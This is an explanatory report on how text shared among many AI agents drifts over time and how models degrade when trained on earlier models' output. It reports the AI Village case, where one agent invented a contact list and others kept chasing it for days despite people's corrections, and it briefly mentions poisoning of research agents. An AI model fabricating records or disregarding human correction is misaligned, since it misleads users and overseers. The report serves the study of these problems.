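# Slow drift in information shared by many AI agents

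## What is a shared information commons, and what counts as slow drift?

An information commons is a body of text that many parties can read and add to. The public web is the largest example, and others include a wiki or a folder of notes that several AI programs share. Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly everything in such places. Programs now write a good deal of it, and other programs read what they write. *SlopShape* (2026) cites an estimate by the firm Graphite that programs write roughly half of new English web articles. Slow drift is a gradual change in the content or tone of a commons that comes from many ordinary acts of reading and rewriting and does not reflect new evidence.

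These programs run on language models. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Given the words so far, the model assigns a likelihood to each word that might come next. To produce a text, the software picks a likely word, adds it to the end and repeats. The likelihoods depend on billions of numbers called parameters, which developers set by training the model. They run it over an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the parameters slightly wherever its predictions are wrong. Chatting with the model does not change the parameters, which stay fixed until someone trains it again.

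A model's answer can draw on its parameters and on its input, which is the user's question plus any text the surrounding software adds. Retrieval means fetching documents that match a question and adding them to that input. An agent is a system built on a language model that acts over several steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that use tools, create files, act on the web and delegate work to other agents with little or no human oversight. An agent writing a buyer's guide might search the web, read eight pages, and then write and publish a ninth, so that the next agent with a similar job finds nine pages.

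### How published text gets back into AI systems

Published text gets back to models fastest through search. OpenAI runs one web crawler that gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results and a separate program that visits a page live when a user's question calls for it. A live visit can put a page into a model's input minutes after publication, while a page that must first enter a search index usually takes longer, perhaps days. Neither route changes the model's parameters, and if the publisher deletes the page, its direct influence ends once the index is updated. The page may still have an indirect influence, because people and agents may already have written other pages from the answers it shaped.

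Text also returns to agents through memory. Many agent systems keep shared notes, files or a wiki, and some agents also read and edit public wikis. One agent can read another's note within minutes, again with no change to any agent's parameters, but the note can keep influencing work for as long as it is stored. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a name suited to a mailing list, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

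Training is the slow route by which published text returns to AI agents, and the only one that changes the model itself. OpenAI has a third crawler for pages that may be used in training, and if a site allows both this crawler and the search crawler, the company may use a single crawl for both purposes. Bengio and colleagues say the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months. Developers also have to collect and filter the text beforehand, and refine and test the model afterward, so many months, sometimes years, are likely to pass between a page's publication and the release of a model trained on it. Deleting the page after training doesn't change the model. Developers sometimes train on model output on purpose, but *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) points out that they also do so unintentionally, because web-scale collection picks it up.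 Over several generations, this can lead to model collapse, in which models lose quality or variety.

These routes affect one another. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) studied 158,099 answers that AI search engines gave to commercial questions. They found that ChatGPT adds brand names it learned in training to its search queries and prefers websites it learned about the same way. Training therefore affects which pages a search returns, and so which pages the next writer works from. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) calls this loop "epistemic recursion" and argues, more from structure than from measurement, that it can detach the web's knowledge from its human origins without any deliberate action. People are still part of the loop. Riis (2026) notes in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that they choose which machine drafts to publish, and that ranking, moderation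 and testing then affect which of those drafts anyone sees.

### Three tests for slow drift

A change in a commons counts as drift if it is gradual, no single insertion explains it, and it does not follow new evidence about the world.

Gradual drift is better measured in edits than in calendar time. Agents can rewrite a shared note a hundred times in an afternoon, while a wiki article may take ten years to get as many edits. In both cases, the drift is gradual if each edit changes the text only a little.

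A change passes the test about insertions if most of it would still have happened with any one text deleted from the history. The AI Village case fails because there would have been no empty file and no search without o3's invented list. It was an accident that spread, and it is mainly useful for showing how a shared file can carry a belief from agent to agent. Reid and colleagues use the term "shared-understanding drift" for a group of agents whose common vocabulary and records stop matching the facts without any initial error. Their term is close to slow drift but broader in that the change can also be fast.

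A change counts as drift only if the wording moved when the evidence did not, or moved further than the evidence warranted. This is the test people are most likely to leave out, and without it the definition would include the normal updating of any healthy encyclopaedia. Medical guidance, for example, changes over the years as trial results are published. Hundreds of editors each alter a sentence or two, and nobody could point to the edit that changed the guidance, but the commons is working properly. A page that stays the same while the evidence changes is stale, which is a different fault. The evidence test makes drift hard to establish, because a researcher needs to know both what the pages contained and what the evidence supported at each date, and the second is often in dispute.

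Slow drift in this sense is broader than what Riis calls "drift". Riis uses the word only for changes due to chance, which are more clearly called sampling drift. Each round of text is a finite sample of the last, so rare wordings can disappear even though nobody prefers to lose them. Slow drift also includes the effects of selection, where filters such as ranking or editing let some text through more often than other text, and of transmission bias, where a writer or model tends to alter text in a particular direction when passing it on.

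### An invented example: two patients in 400

In a made-up example, the report on a drug trial reads, "Of 400 patients who took the drug, two developed an irregular heartbeat. No other serious side effects appeared." Four agents then write about the drug, each working from the previous agent's page.

1. "An irregular heartbeat occurred in 0.5% of patients."
2. "An irregular heartbeat is a rare side effect."
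3. "Serious side effects are rare, and most patients tolerate the drug well."
4. "The drug is generally safe."

A reasonable person could defend each of these rewrites. The percentage in the first is correct, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 1.8%. Readers can tell that the estimate is shaky from "two of 400" but not from "0.5%". In the second, "rare" is a fair everyday description of one patient in 200, though European drug labels use that word only for side effects in fewer than one patient in 1,000 and would call this one "uncommon". The third widens the subject from one side effect to all serious ones, which is still a fair account of the trial. The fourth doesn't mention the heart. A patient with a heart condition who asks a chatbot about the drug may now get an answer based on that last page, which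 would give them no reason to ask further.

The chain passes all three tests. Each step was small, no single step changed "two of 400" to "generally safe", and nobody examined another patient along the way.

Suppose instead that between the first and second rewrites, a new trial of 40,000 patients finds 20 cases, or one in 2,000. The agent writing the second version reads that trial and writes "rare". The word and the date are the same as before, but now the evidence supports the word, even by the standard of the drug labels. Comparing the two versions of the page would not show whether the evidence supports "rare", so someone would have to look at the trials.

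### What can move, and what can shrink

Three things changed in the invented example, and each can change without the others. The facts changed when the count disappeared. Confidence rose from the tentative estimate that the trial supported to a flat assurance on the last page. The framing, meaning the choice of emphasis, tone and attribution, shifted from risk to reassurance. Framing can change even when every fact stays the same. For example, "Two of 400 patients developed an irregular heartbeat" and "398 of 400 patients kept a normal heartbeat" report the same result, but most readers will get different impressions from them.

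*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) reports an experiment in which reusing generated articles made a false claim appear more often, even though fewer articles endorsed it. Four language models wrote short articles over five rounds about twelve factual matters, using source material that mixed a true account with a false one. From the third round on, some models received the previous round's articles as part of their input, while others received the same amount of outside material instead. The models' parameters stayed fixed. By the last round, reusing the articles had raised the share containing the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points and lowered the share openly endorsing it by 8.33 points. The models were more careful about the claim but also more likely to pass it on, often as something that others had reported. A check that looked only for endorsement would have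 scored this as an improvement. The results varied between facts and between models, and the outside material contained three false accounts for every true one, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what would happen on the open web.

Variety, by contrast, is a property of the whole collection. Suppose ten pages on the invented drug range from "avoid it if you have a heart condition" to "no concerns", and a year later all ten read "generally safe". The average tone may hardly have changed, and each page may be defensible on its own, but the cautious minority has gone. Minority views and little-known facts belong to what statisticians call the tail of a distribution, meaning its rare items. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports a similar loss within texts. After 100 rounds of passing from one AI system to another, texts contained less factual information and fewer perspectives than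 the originals, yet human readers rated them as more polished and more credible, so readers' approval is a poor way to detect this loss.

### Drift, attack and the ground between

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of text meant to change how a model behaves. It can use all the same routes as drift. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), for instance, examines which sources research agents draw on and how an attacker could plant material in the posts and comments among them. Poisoning differs from drift in its cause, which affects what anyone can do about it. An investigator who finds the text a culprit planted can remove it. Drift has no culprit to ban, and every page in the chain may be one that a sensible moderator would keep.

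Commercial writing falls between the two. Companies want chatbots to name their products, and a trade called generative engine optimisation has developed to help them. *GEOHunter* (2026) describes agencies in China that sell placement on a dozen content platforms as a way to get a brand recommended by AI assistants, and that increasingly write the paid articles for machines to read. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, search specialists had noticed by May 2025 that Google's AI answers were citing, as authorities, lists in which a company ranked itself the best in its field.

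Regulators and platforms have begun to draw a line based on purpose. In 2026, China's internet regulator classed malicious marketing of this kind as a form of AI data poisoning. Google now counts attempts to manipulate its AI responses as spam, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) dates that wording to May 2026. Purpose is a tolerable test for a single campaign. An agency that plants the same flattering list on a dozen sites is trying to change a model's answers, and it is fair to call that an attack.

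It works less well for the combined effect of what everyone does. Chen and Koudas found that engines cite a page more often when its title and paragraphs match the questions people ask, and matching readers' questions is also good writing practice. If ten thousand mattress companies each improve their own pages this way, the web's account of mattresses may grow steadily more enthusiastic even though the mattresses are no better. Each company has a motive for changing its own pages, but none planned the overall shift, and removing any one company's pages would not undo it. That combined effect is slow drift, produced by selection, even if some of the individual campaigns are attacks.

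## Why would repeated copying change a body of text when nobody intends it?

A commons can change without anyone intending it because of chance, because its writers share habits, and because filters let some texts through more often than others. Biologists and linguists worked out much of the mathematics before language models existed, to explain how genes and spoken languages change. It describes fairly exactly how fast each of these causes acts and what limits it, but only for writers much simpler than a modern model.

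### Sampling drift: losing a view by luck

Suppose 1% of the pages about a drug warn people with heart conditions, and an agent writes a new overview after reading 100 pages about the drug, picked at random. The chance that it sees no warning is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. So in more than a third of cases the agent would have no warning to pass on, even though it had no bias against warnings. In general, a random sample of M pages misses a view found in a fraction p of all pages with probability (1 − p)^M. A sample of 100 would miss a view found in 10% of pages only about three times in 100,000.

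Riis builds this into a process that repeats. Some minority form, which could be a word, a phrase or a view, has a share μ of the text. In each round, writers replace a fraction α of the text with new material made of M random samples from the current text. If K of those samples carry the minority form, its new share is

μ′ = (1 − α)μ + αK/M

On average K equals μM, so the expected new share is still μ. But K varies from batch to batch with a variance of Mμ(1 − μ), which gives the new share a variance of α²μ(1 − μ)/M. If writers replace everything each round (α = 1) using 100 samples, the share of a form that starts at 10% has a standard deviation of three percentage points after one round. The share might move to 7% or 13%, and the next round starts from there, with no tendency to return to 10%.

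With full replacement, this is the Wright–Fisher model, which geneticists use to describe how gene variants spread or disappear by chance. A form's share of the text wanders until it reaches 0% or 100%, then stays there, because nobody can copy a form that no longer appears. Since the expected share never changes, a form that starts at 10% has a 10% chance of taking over the whole text and a 90% chance of vanishing. The process takes longer when writers replace only part of a text of fixed size each round, but Riis proves that the odds are the same.

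Drift by chance can be very slow. Under full replacement, the probability that two randomly chosen samples differ falls by a fraction 1/M each round, so it halves in about 69 rounds when M is 100 and in about 690,000 rounds when M is a million. Chance alone therefore poses little threat to a common view on a topic with a million pages, but it does threaten rare views and topics that only a handful of pages cover, however large the rest of the web is.

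Phrases disappear faster than words. Riis ran the loop on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, using a simple model that chooses each word by looking at the two before it. After 12 rounds of full replacement, 47% of the distinct words survived but only 21% of the distinct three-word sequences. When the model replaced a quarter of the text each round, 86% of the words and 72% of the sequences survived. Some losses are harmless. In a similar run on Jane Austen's novels, the process removed rare misspellings that Riis had planted, along with rare words that belonged there.

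### How much outside text is enough?

Sampling drift is easy to limit if some text keeps arriving from outside the loop, for instance from people reporting what they have seen. Suppose writers replace the whole text each round, and a fraction γ of the M new samples comes from outside, where the minority form has a constant share π. If the form's current share in the text is μ, a new sample carries it with probability (1 − γ)μ + γπ. The average share therefore moves a fraction γ of the way towards π every round and converges to π.

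The variance around that average, V, has two sources. Copying carries over the previous round's spread, reduced to (1 − γ)²V because only part of the text is copied. Sampling then adds new noise, which averages [π(1 − π) − (1 − γ)²V]/M. Once V stops changing, it must satisfy

V = (1 − γ)²V + [π(1 − π) − (1 − γ)²V]/M

Solving for V, and ignoring terms that are tiny when γ is small and M is large, gives

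V ≈ π(1 − π)/(1 + 2γM)

In a loop of 1,000 samples a round, a view eventually takes over or vanishes if no text comes from outside. If ten of the samples each round come from outside text in which the view has a 30% share, its share in the loop stays around 30%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. With 100 outside samples a round, the standard deviation is about three points.

γM is the number of outside samples per round. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) reaches the same result from the genetics of migration, treating outside data as immigrants. If variety is measured as the chance that two random samples differ, one outside sample per round preserves two thirds of the source's variety and ten preserve 95%, no matter how large the rest of the text is.

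Those percentages describe overall variety, and a particular rare view can still be missing most of the time. If each round includes ten outside samples, a warning that makes up 1% of outside text will appear in about one round in ten. Gilestro calculates that even with 1/p outside samples a round (100 for this warning), an item with share p has only a 63% chance of being included. The outside text also has to be about the right subject. In Gilestro's simulation, a fixed supply of outside text aimed at one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, but the same supply spread over ten topics preserved 7%.

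The derivation takes the outside supply as given, and Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, argues that it shouldn't. In Le's model, people can either research a fact themselves at some cost or ask an AI model at almost no cost. As more people ask, more of what people write repeats the AI model, and the next AI model becomes less accurate. This continues until asking and researching are equally worthwhile. If research costs 30% of what a right answer is worth, the AI model ends up right 70% of the time, and people are on average no better off than they were without it. That last result holds only if everyone faces the same cost, because people who find research unusually hard do gain. Le has not tested this theory on real users, but it gives a reason to expect γ to shrink as people come to rely on AI systems.

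### Transmission bias: sliding towards what writers already expect

Unlike sampling drift, writers' changes usually lean in a particular direction. Iterated learning is the standard theory of how these leanings build up. In this theory, each learner in a chain learns from examples the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains of ideally rational learners. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing evidence. It uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of hypotheses that explain the examples well and lower that of the others, then adopts one hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if all the learners share a prior, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis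 approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed. The proof requires only that the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other.

In a small example, a drug is either safe (prior 0.7) or risky (prior 0.3). A writer who believes it is safe produces a favourable report with probability 0.6 and an unfavourable one with probability 0.4. For a writer who believes it is risky, these probabilities are reversed. Each learner reads one report.

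Suppose the first writer believes "risky". The report is unfavourable with probability 0.6, in which case the second writer's probability for "safe" becomes (0.7 × 0.4)/(0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or 61%. The report is favourable with probability 0.4, and the same calculation then gives 78%. The chance that the second writer believes "safe" is therefore 0.6 × 0.61 + 0.4 × 0.78, or 68%. If the first writer had believed "safe", the chance would have been 71%. One generation later, both figures are within a tenth of a percentage point of 70%, and they stay there.

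Each learner in this chain reasons correctly about the report it has read. But every learner applies the prior again, while the original writer's belief enters only once. Giving the learners more to read slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends, as the table shows for chains that start from "risky".

| Generation | Believe "safe": one report each | Believe "safe": ten reports each | Believe "safe": one report each, learners pick the likeliest |
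|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 68% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 70% | 65% | 100% |
| 3 | 70% | 68% | 100% |
| Long run | 70% | 70% | 100% |

The last column shows what happens if learners adopt the likeliest hypothesis instead of choosing at random in proportion to each hypothesis's probability. Even an unfavourable report leaves "safe" at 61%, so every learner after the first picks it, although the prior favours it only mildly. With stronger evidence, such as likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, an unfavourable report would bring "safe" down to 21%, and learners would believe whatever report they read. Over a long chain, they would hold each belief half the time, and the prior of 0.7 would make no difference.

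Software that runs language models can similarly either sample each word in proportion to its likelihood or always pick the most likely one. If the training text uses "safe" 60% of the time in some context and "usually safe" 40% of the time, a model that samples will roughly reproduce that split, while one that always picks the most likely word will write "safe" every time. Many systems are set somewhere between the two, so they tend to favour common wordings even when they have learned the proportions correctly.

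People also show the effect that Griffiths and Kalish predicted. In *Iterated Learning* (Kalish and colleagues, 2007), participants learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers, and the chains of participants settled on relationships that matched people's own expectations. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), the chains ended at a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relationship they started from.

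Outside text is much less effective against transmission bias than against chance. Suppose each round of copying turns a fraction b of the minority statements into the majority view, while a fraction γ of the text comes from an unbiased outside source in which the minority has share π. The average minority share then settles at γπ/[1 − (1 − γ)(1 − b)], or roughly πγ/(γ + b). If the minority has 10% of the outside text and γ is 1%, it ends up with 5% of the commons when b is 1% and less than 2% when b is 5%.

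The number of samples, M, does not appear in that formula. Outside samples can limit random drift if enough of them arrive, whatever the size of the commons, but they can limit a bias only if they make up a large enough share of the text. Ten honest reports a round would preserve most of the variety in a commons of a billion texts if the copying were neutral, but would do almost nothing if the copiers were even slightly biased.

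### Selection: which texts get copied again

A filter changes the mix of texts even if every writer copies faithfully. In Riis's model, the published share of a text is its share among the drafts, multiplied by its chance of passing the filter and divided by the average chance of passing. If a ranking system is 10% more likely to show reassuring pages about a drug than cautious ones, and writers copy from what it shows, the ratio of reassuring to cautious pages grows by 10% every round. If cautious pages start as half of the total, they fall to about 1% after 49 rounds. With 10,000 samples a round, sampling drift alone would typically move their share by only three or four percentage points in that time. In a large commons, weak selection and weak bias should therefore matter far more than sampling drift, except for views that are already rare.

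Riis also asks what filtering does to structure that runs through long stretches of text. In the repeating sequence 00110011, the last two symbols always determine the next one, but 0 and 1 are equally likely to follow any single symbol. A writer who sees only the last symbol would therefore continue the sequence at random, and the pattern would be lost. Riis calls a text shallow if a short window captures all its structure.

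Riis calls publication descriptive when writers publish in line with what the commons already contains and apply no test of quality, however far they plan ahead. Riis proves that a text can remain stable under descriptive publication only if it is shallow, at which point planning ahead no longer gives a writer any advantage. Publication is normative when writers publish what meets some standard, such as code that passes its tests or a valid proof. Longer structure can then survive, provided the standard requires it.

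In a simulation with a five-symbol alphabet, writers with a three-symbol window produced 20% of each round's text, and writers who worked in five-symbol blocks produced the rest. In the descriptive run, the block writers recycled blocks from the current text. After 40 rounds, a model with a three-symbol window could reproduce the text's five-symbol statistics almost perfectly. In the normative run, the gap between that model and the text settled at 2.57 bits per block, out of a possible 4.64. This gap is the extra space needed to store each block using the model.

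The 2.57 bits are weaker evidence for quality filters than they seem. The block writers in the normative run drew on a fixed set of blocks that Riis had generated at random beforehand, independently of the current text, rather than producing drafts and keeping the good ones. In effect, 80% of every round came from outside the loop, and a supply that large would preserve any structure, good or bad. The theorem also assumes a standard that requires long structure, so the conclusion that long structure survives follows largely from that assumption.

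Experiments with language models give some more direct evidence that the kind of filter matters. Guo and colleagues found that language models trained on their own output kept a systematic link between form and meaning if a filter chose texts by their usefulness for other tasks, but not if it chose at random. Le filtered the output of a small language model, OPT-125m, by keeping the half that the model itself rated most likely. After ten rounds, 5% of the rare words remained, against 57% when Le kept a random half. Le argues that a filter based on resemblance to existing text can only reinforce what is already common, while a check against the world brings in new information. In Le's simpler models, a filter that favoured rare words saved more of them, but it also saved the errors around them.

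This filtering also affects later models. Riis proves that a model trained to predict the next word will learn the proportions in the published text, as far as its design allows. If a ranking system has made cautious pages rare among the texts collected for training, the model will learn that caution is rare, even without access to the ranking system or the pages it ranked low.

### How much of this applies to modern models?

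The formulas for sampling drift are very accurate for writers that fit their assumptions. Le trained a chain of three-word-sequence models, like Riis's, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and another on *Moby-Dick*, and predicted how many rare words would remain using the Wright–Fisher model. The predictions were within three percentage points in every round, with nothing adjusted to fit the results. About a fifth of the rare words survived 12 rounds with no fresh text, and about half survived with 10% fresh text.

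The Wright–Fisher model is less accurate for neural networks. It predicted that OPT-125m would keep 33% of its rare words after ten rounds of training on its own output, but OPT-125m kept 59%. Le restarted each generation from the same original parameters, which probably supplied words that the latest text had lost. Gilestro found that networks that generated sequences lost variety more slowly than predicted, because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image generator lost variety faster than predicted because it concentrated on its most common outputs.

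The calculation for missing a rare view should still hold for modern agents, because it depends on the sample, not the reader. An agent that reads eight randomly chosen pages has a 43% chance of missing a view found in a tenth of all pages. The loss need not be permanent, though, because old pages often stay online and a model may remember a view that no recent page mentions. Outside text should still help, but the figures of two thirds and 95% assume independent samples, and a thousand copies of one press release provide little more information than one.

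Transmission bias probably affects AI agents too, with repeated rewriting pushing a text in the direction that most of the models writing about the subject lean, if they lean the same way. A commons in which a few companies' models do much of the writing is closer to the assumption of a shared prior than human societies are. The claim that the text will end up exactly at the models' prior is conjecture. Griffiths and Kalish extended their proof from single chains to large populations, but their learners still learn only from other learners, never from the world or an original document. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to estimate language models' priors, but cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

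The result about shallow text is the hardest to apply. Riis notes that modern models' windows now exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and does not claim that these models behave like short-window ones. Such windows are longer than almost any web page, so the theorem does not imply that a page will lose any internal structure. If models make poor use of distant text in their windows, unfiltered machine writing might still make prose more generic, but experiments would have to show this.

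## What happens to models trained on the output of earlier models?

Models usually get worse over several generations if each one trains only on text that the previous one generated. The damage is much smaller if the original human text stays in the training data, although rare material can still disappear. Most of the evidence for both results comes from small models and simple mathematics, and researchers disagree about which kinds of damage should be called model collapse.

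### A chain of models trained on Wikipedia

Much of the debate goes back to an experiment that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned (further trained) Meta's OPT-125m on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The fine-tuned model then wrote a 64-token continuation of every block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process up to generation nine. They ran the whole experiment five times.

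The paper scores each model by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before any fine-tuning and an average of 34 after training on the real articles. The paper reports that performance fell "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when later generations saw no original text. This probably means perplexity rose from 20 to 28, although 20 doesn't match the 34 the paper gives earlier. When each generation's training also included a random 10% of the original data, the models got only slightly worse. Even without original text, the later models predicted Wikipedia far better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning.

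The models could still write very bad text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the generation-zero model continued with confused but relevant remarks about architecture, while the generation-nine model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Shumailov and colleagues used the first model to score text written by later models, to check whether it had lost variety. A growing share of the text was highly probable under the first model, which suggests that the tail of the original data was disappearing. But a small part of the text became so improbable that the first model would almost never have produced it. The later models had lost some of the rare content in the original data and gained a new tail of errors.

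Two design choices made collapse more likely. First, the models wrote by beam search, which compares several candidate continuations and keeps the most probable, so they favoured common wordings from the start. The experiment therefore combines transmission bias with sampling drift. Second, in the harsher version, each generation's text completely replaced the previous generation's.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

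Researchers call that last arrangement "replace". The alternative, "accumulate", adds new model output to all the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that accumulation is closer to practice. Old web pages don't vanish when new ones appear, and training sets have grown. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model and 15 trillion for Llama 3.

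They compared the two regimes in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each outcome is a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T real observations. It then generates T new outcomes using its estimated weights and fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. After n generations, the average squared error on real data, beyond the noise that no model could predict, is

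Replace: E = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

Accumulate: E = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Under replacement, each generation adds the full effect of its own noise to the error it inherited. Under accumulation, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise moves the estimate 1/n as far and adds 1/n² as much squared error. The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

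The table gives each error as a multiple of the first model's error. In the middle column, each generation discards all earlier data but trains on a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one.

| Generations | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Long run | No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

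With 10 inputs, 111 observations and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.1. After ten generations, the error is 1.0 under replacement and about 0.155 under accumulation. The middle column shows that accumulation helps largely because it keeps the old data, since extra synthetic data alone only slows the models' decline.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose when model output replaced the earlier training data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to that data. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories at a kindergarten reading level, so the "real" data contained few rare features that could be lost.

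Their experiment with pictures of faces is more informative about tails. Accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error, and the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender. But the image generator seemed to stop producing smaller details such as glasses. A model can therefore avoid collapse, as measured by average error, and still lose some of what it could once produce.

How much real data must remain to prevent collapse depends on the assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical conditions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the real share shrinks towards zero. The sample size each generation needs grows only slowly with the number of generations. The paper also constructs artificial cases that violate those conditions, where models collapse almost at once even though data accumulates.

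Keeping all the data also has a limit, because synthetic data that all descends from one batch of real data cannot contain more information than that batch. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) makes this point but studies a different situation, in which new real data arrives every round but privacy law or other constraints prevent a developer from keeping the old data. If each round has equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight for the real data is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. For estimating an average, that weighting gives a squared error about 38% lower than using the newest real batch alone. The synthetic data helps because it preserves some information from real batches that the developer no longer has.

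### When a small synthetic share stops progress

In these linear models, each generation's errors are random and have no preferred direction. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines synthetic data that is wrong in a consistent way. Its main setting is again linear regression, but the real data follows one fixed relationship and the synthetic data follows another. The synthetic share stays constant as the dataset grows, and the learner treats both kinds of data alike.

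Suppose an outcome really rises by 10 for each unit of some input, but in the synthetic data it rises by 12. If 1% of the data is synthetic, the learner's estimate approaches 10.02 rather than 10 as the dataset grows. In general, if a fraction p of the data is synthetic, the estimate ends up a fraction p of the way from the true relationship to the synthetic one, and the squared error cannot fall below about p² times the squared difference between the two.

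Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse, meaning that larger datasets eventually stop improving the model. They give 1% as an example of a share small enough to cause it, but their mathematics applies to any fixed share, including 0.1%. The minimum error is small at these shares, at one ten-thousandth of the squared mismatch for 1% and one millionth for 0.1%. If the squared mismatch is as large as the noise variance, the minimum error starts to exceed ordinary estimation error at about 10,000 observations per input for a 1% share, and at about a million for 0.1%. By then the model has stopped improving, but it hasn't got worse.

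Giving synthetic data less weight lowers the minimum error but doesn't remove it unless the weight shrinks towards zero. Training in a different order might remove it. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same problem when a model learns from a mixture of real and synthetic data by stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most neural network training, but shows that a simple two-stage procedure avoids it.

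The effect on large language models seems to depend heavily on the kind of synthetic text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no degradation at what it calls foreseeable scales when natural text was mixed with model-written rephrasings. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch often did harm, especially when the total training data was small. This fits the theory, since a rephrasing of a human text should usually stay closer to the original distribution than a new composition would. The experiments covered only one round of training, though, and small differences could still build up over many rounds.

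*The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, June 2026) reports on research suggesting that even tiny amounts of human data may prevent models from degrading. This is plausible for random error, which a few outside samples per round can limit. But tiny amounts would not be enough in the setting of Dohmatob and colleagues, where the error is consistent and persists even when 99% of the data is real.

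### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Several are based on the model's average error on real data, but they differ on whether that error must rise catastrophically, rise at all or grow without limit. Others are based on the range of the model's output, which may lose nearly all its variety, lose the rare cases in the tail or come to include material that the real data could not have contained. Under another definition, a model has collapsed when additional data improves it less than it used to.

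The same graph can count as collapse under one of these definitions but not under another. In one experiment with an image generator, the error score doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

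The Wikipedia experiment has the same problem. Schaeffer and colleagues note that perplexity settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. They conclude that collapse occurred if it means that invented material appears, but not if it means that error grows without limit or the tail of the distribution vanishes. Their conclusion about the tail is debatable, because the models' output moved towards what the first model found most probable.

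The average over many chains of models can also differ from what happens in a typical chain. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous generation's curve. The standard estimate of the variance is correct on average, so the average variance over many chains never falls. In almost every individual chain, however, the variance eventually shrinks to zero, and a few chains with enormous variances keep the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by what happens in a single chain, because nobody can afford to train many chains of large models. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves single-chain results for simple models, showing that collapse is almost certain unless the amount of data grows fast enough or old data stays in use.

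Schaeffer and colleagues also judge the studies by how closely they resemble the work of leading AI companies, which keep adding data, improving its quality and using more computing power. They find the most frightening predictions implausible by that standard, since many depend on deleting all the data after every generation. Some of these researchers also ran the accumulation study, so they could be expected to find accumulation more realistic, but the growth in training sets supports them. They still describe the danger to the tail as real and say that it deserves more attention than the prospect of useless models.

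### Languages and communities in the tail

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) build on that concession in *Position*. They accept that catastrophic collapse often results from the replacement assumption, but they worry that models will become narrower and that this will most harm people whose languages and views are already rare online.

An average score could easily hide this. Suppose a language makes up 0.1% of the test text, and a model's average error on it doubles from 3 to 6. If the error on everything else stays at 2, the overall average rises by only 0.003, or about 0.15%. If the error on the other languages instead fell by 1%, the published score would improve.

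It also takes less synthetic text to make up a large share of the web in a small language. If a language has 10,000 human-written pages, another 10,000 machine-written ones would make half of its web synthetic, while the same number would barely change the proportion in English. Jarvis and colleagues add that filters designed to remove synthetic text may mistake authentic but unusual language for machine output. Such mistakes would shrink the tail that the filters were supposed to protect.

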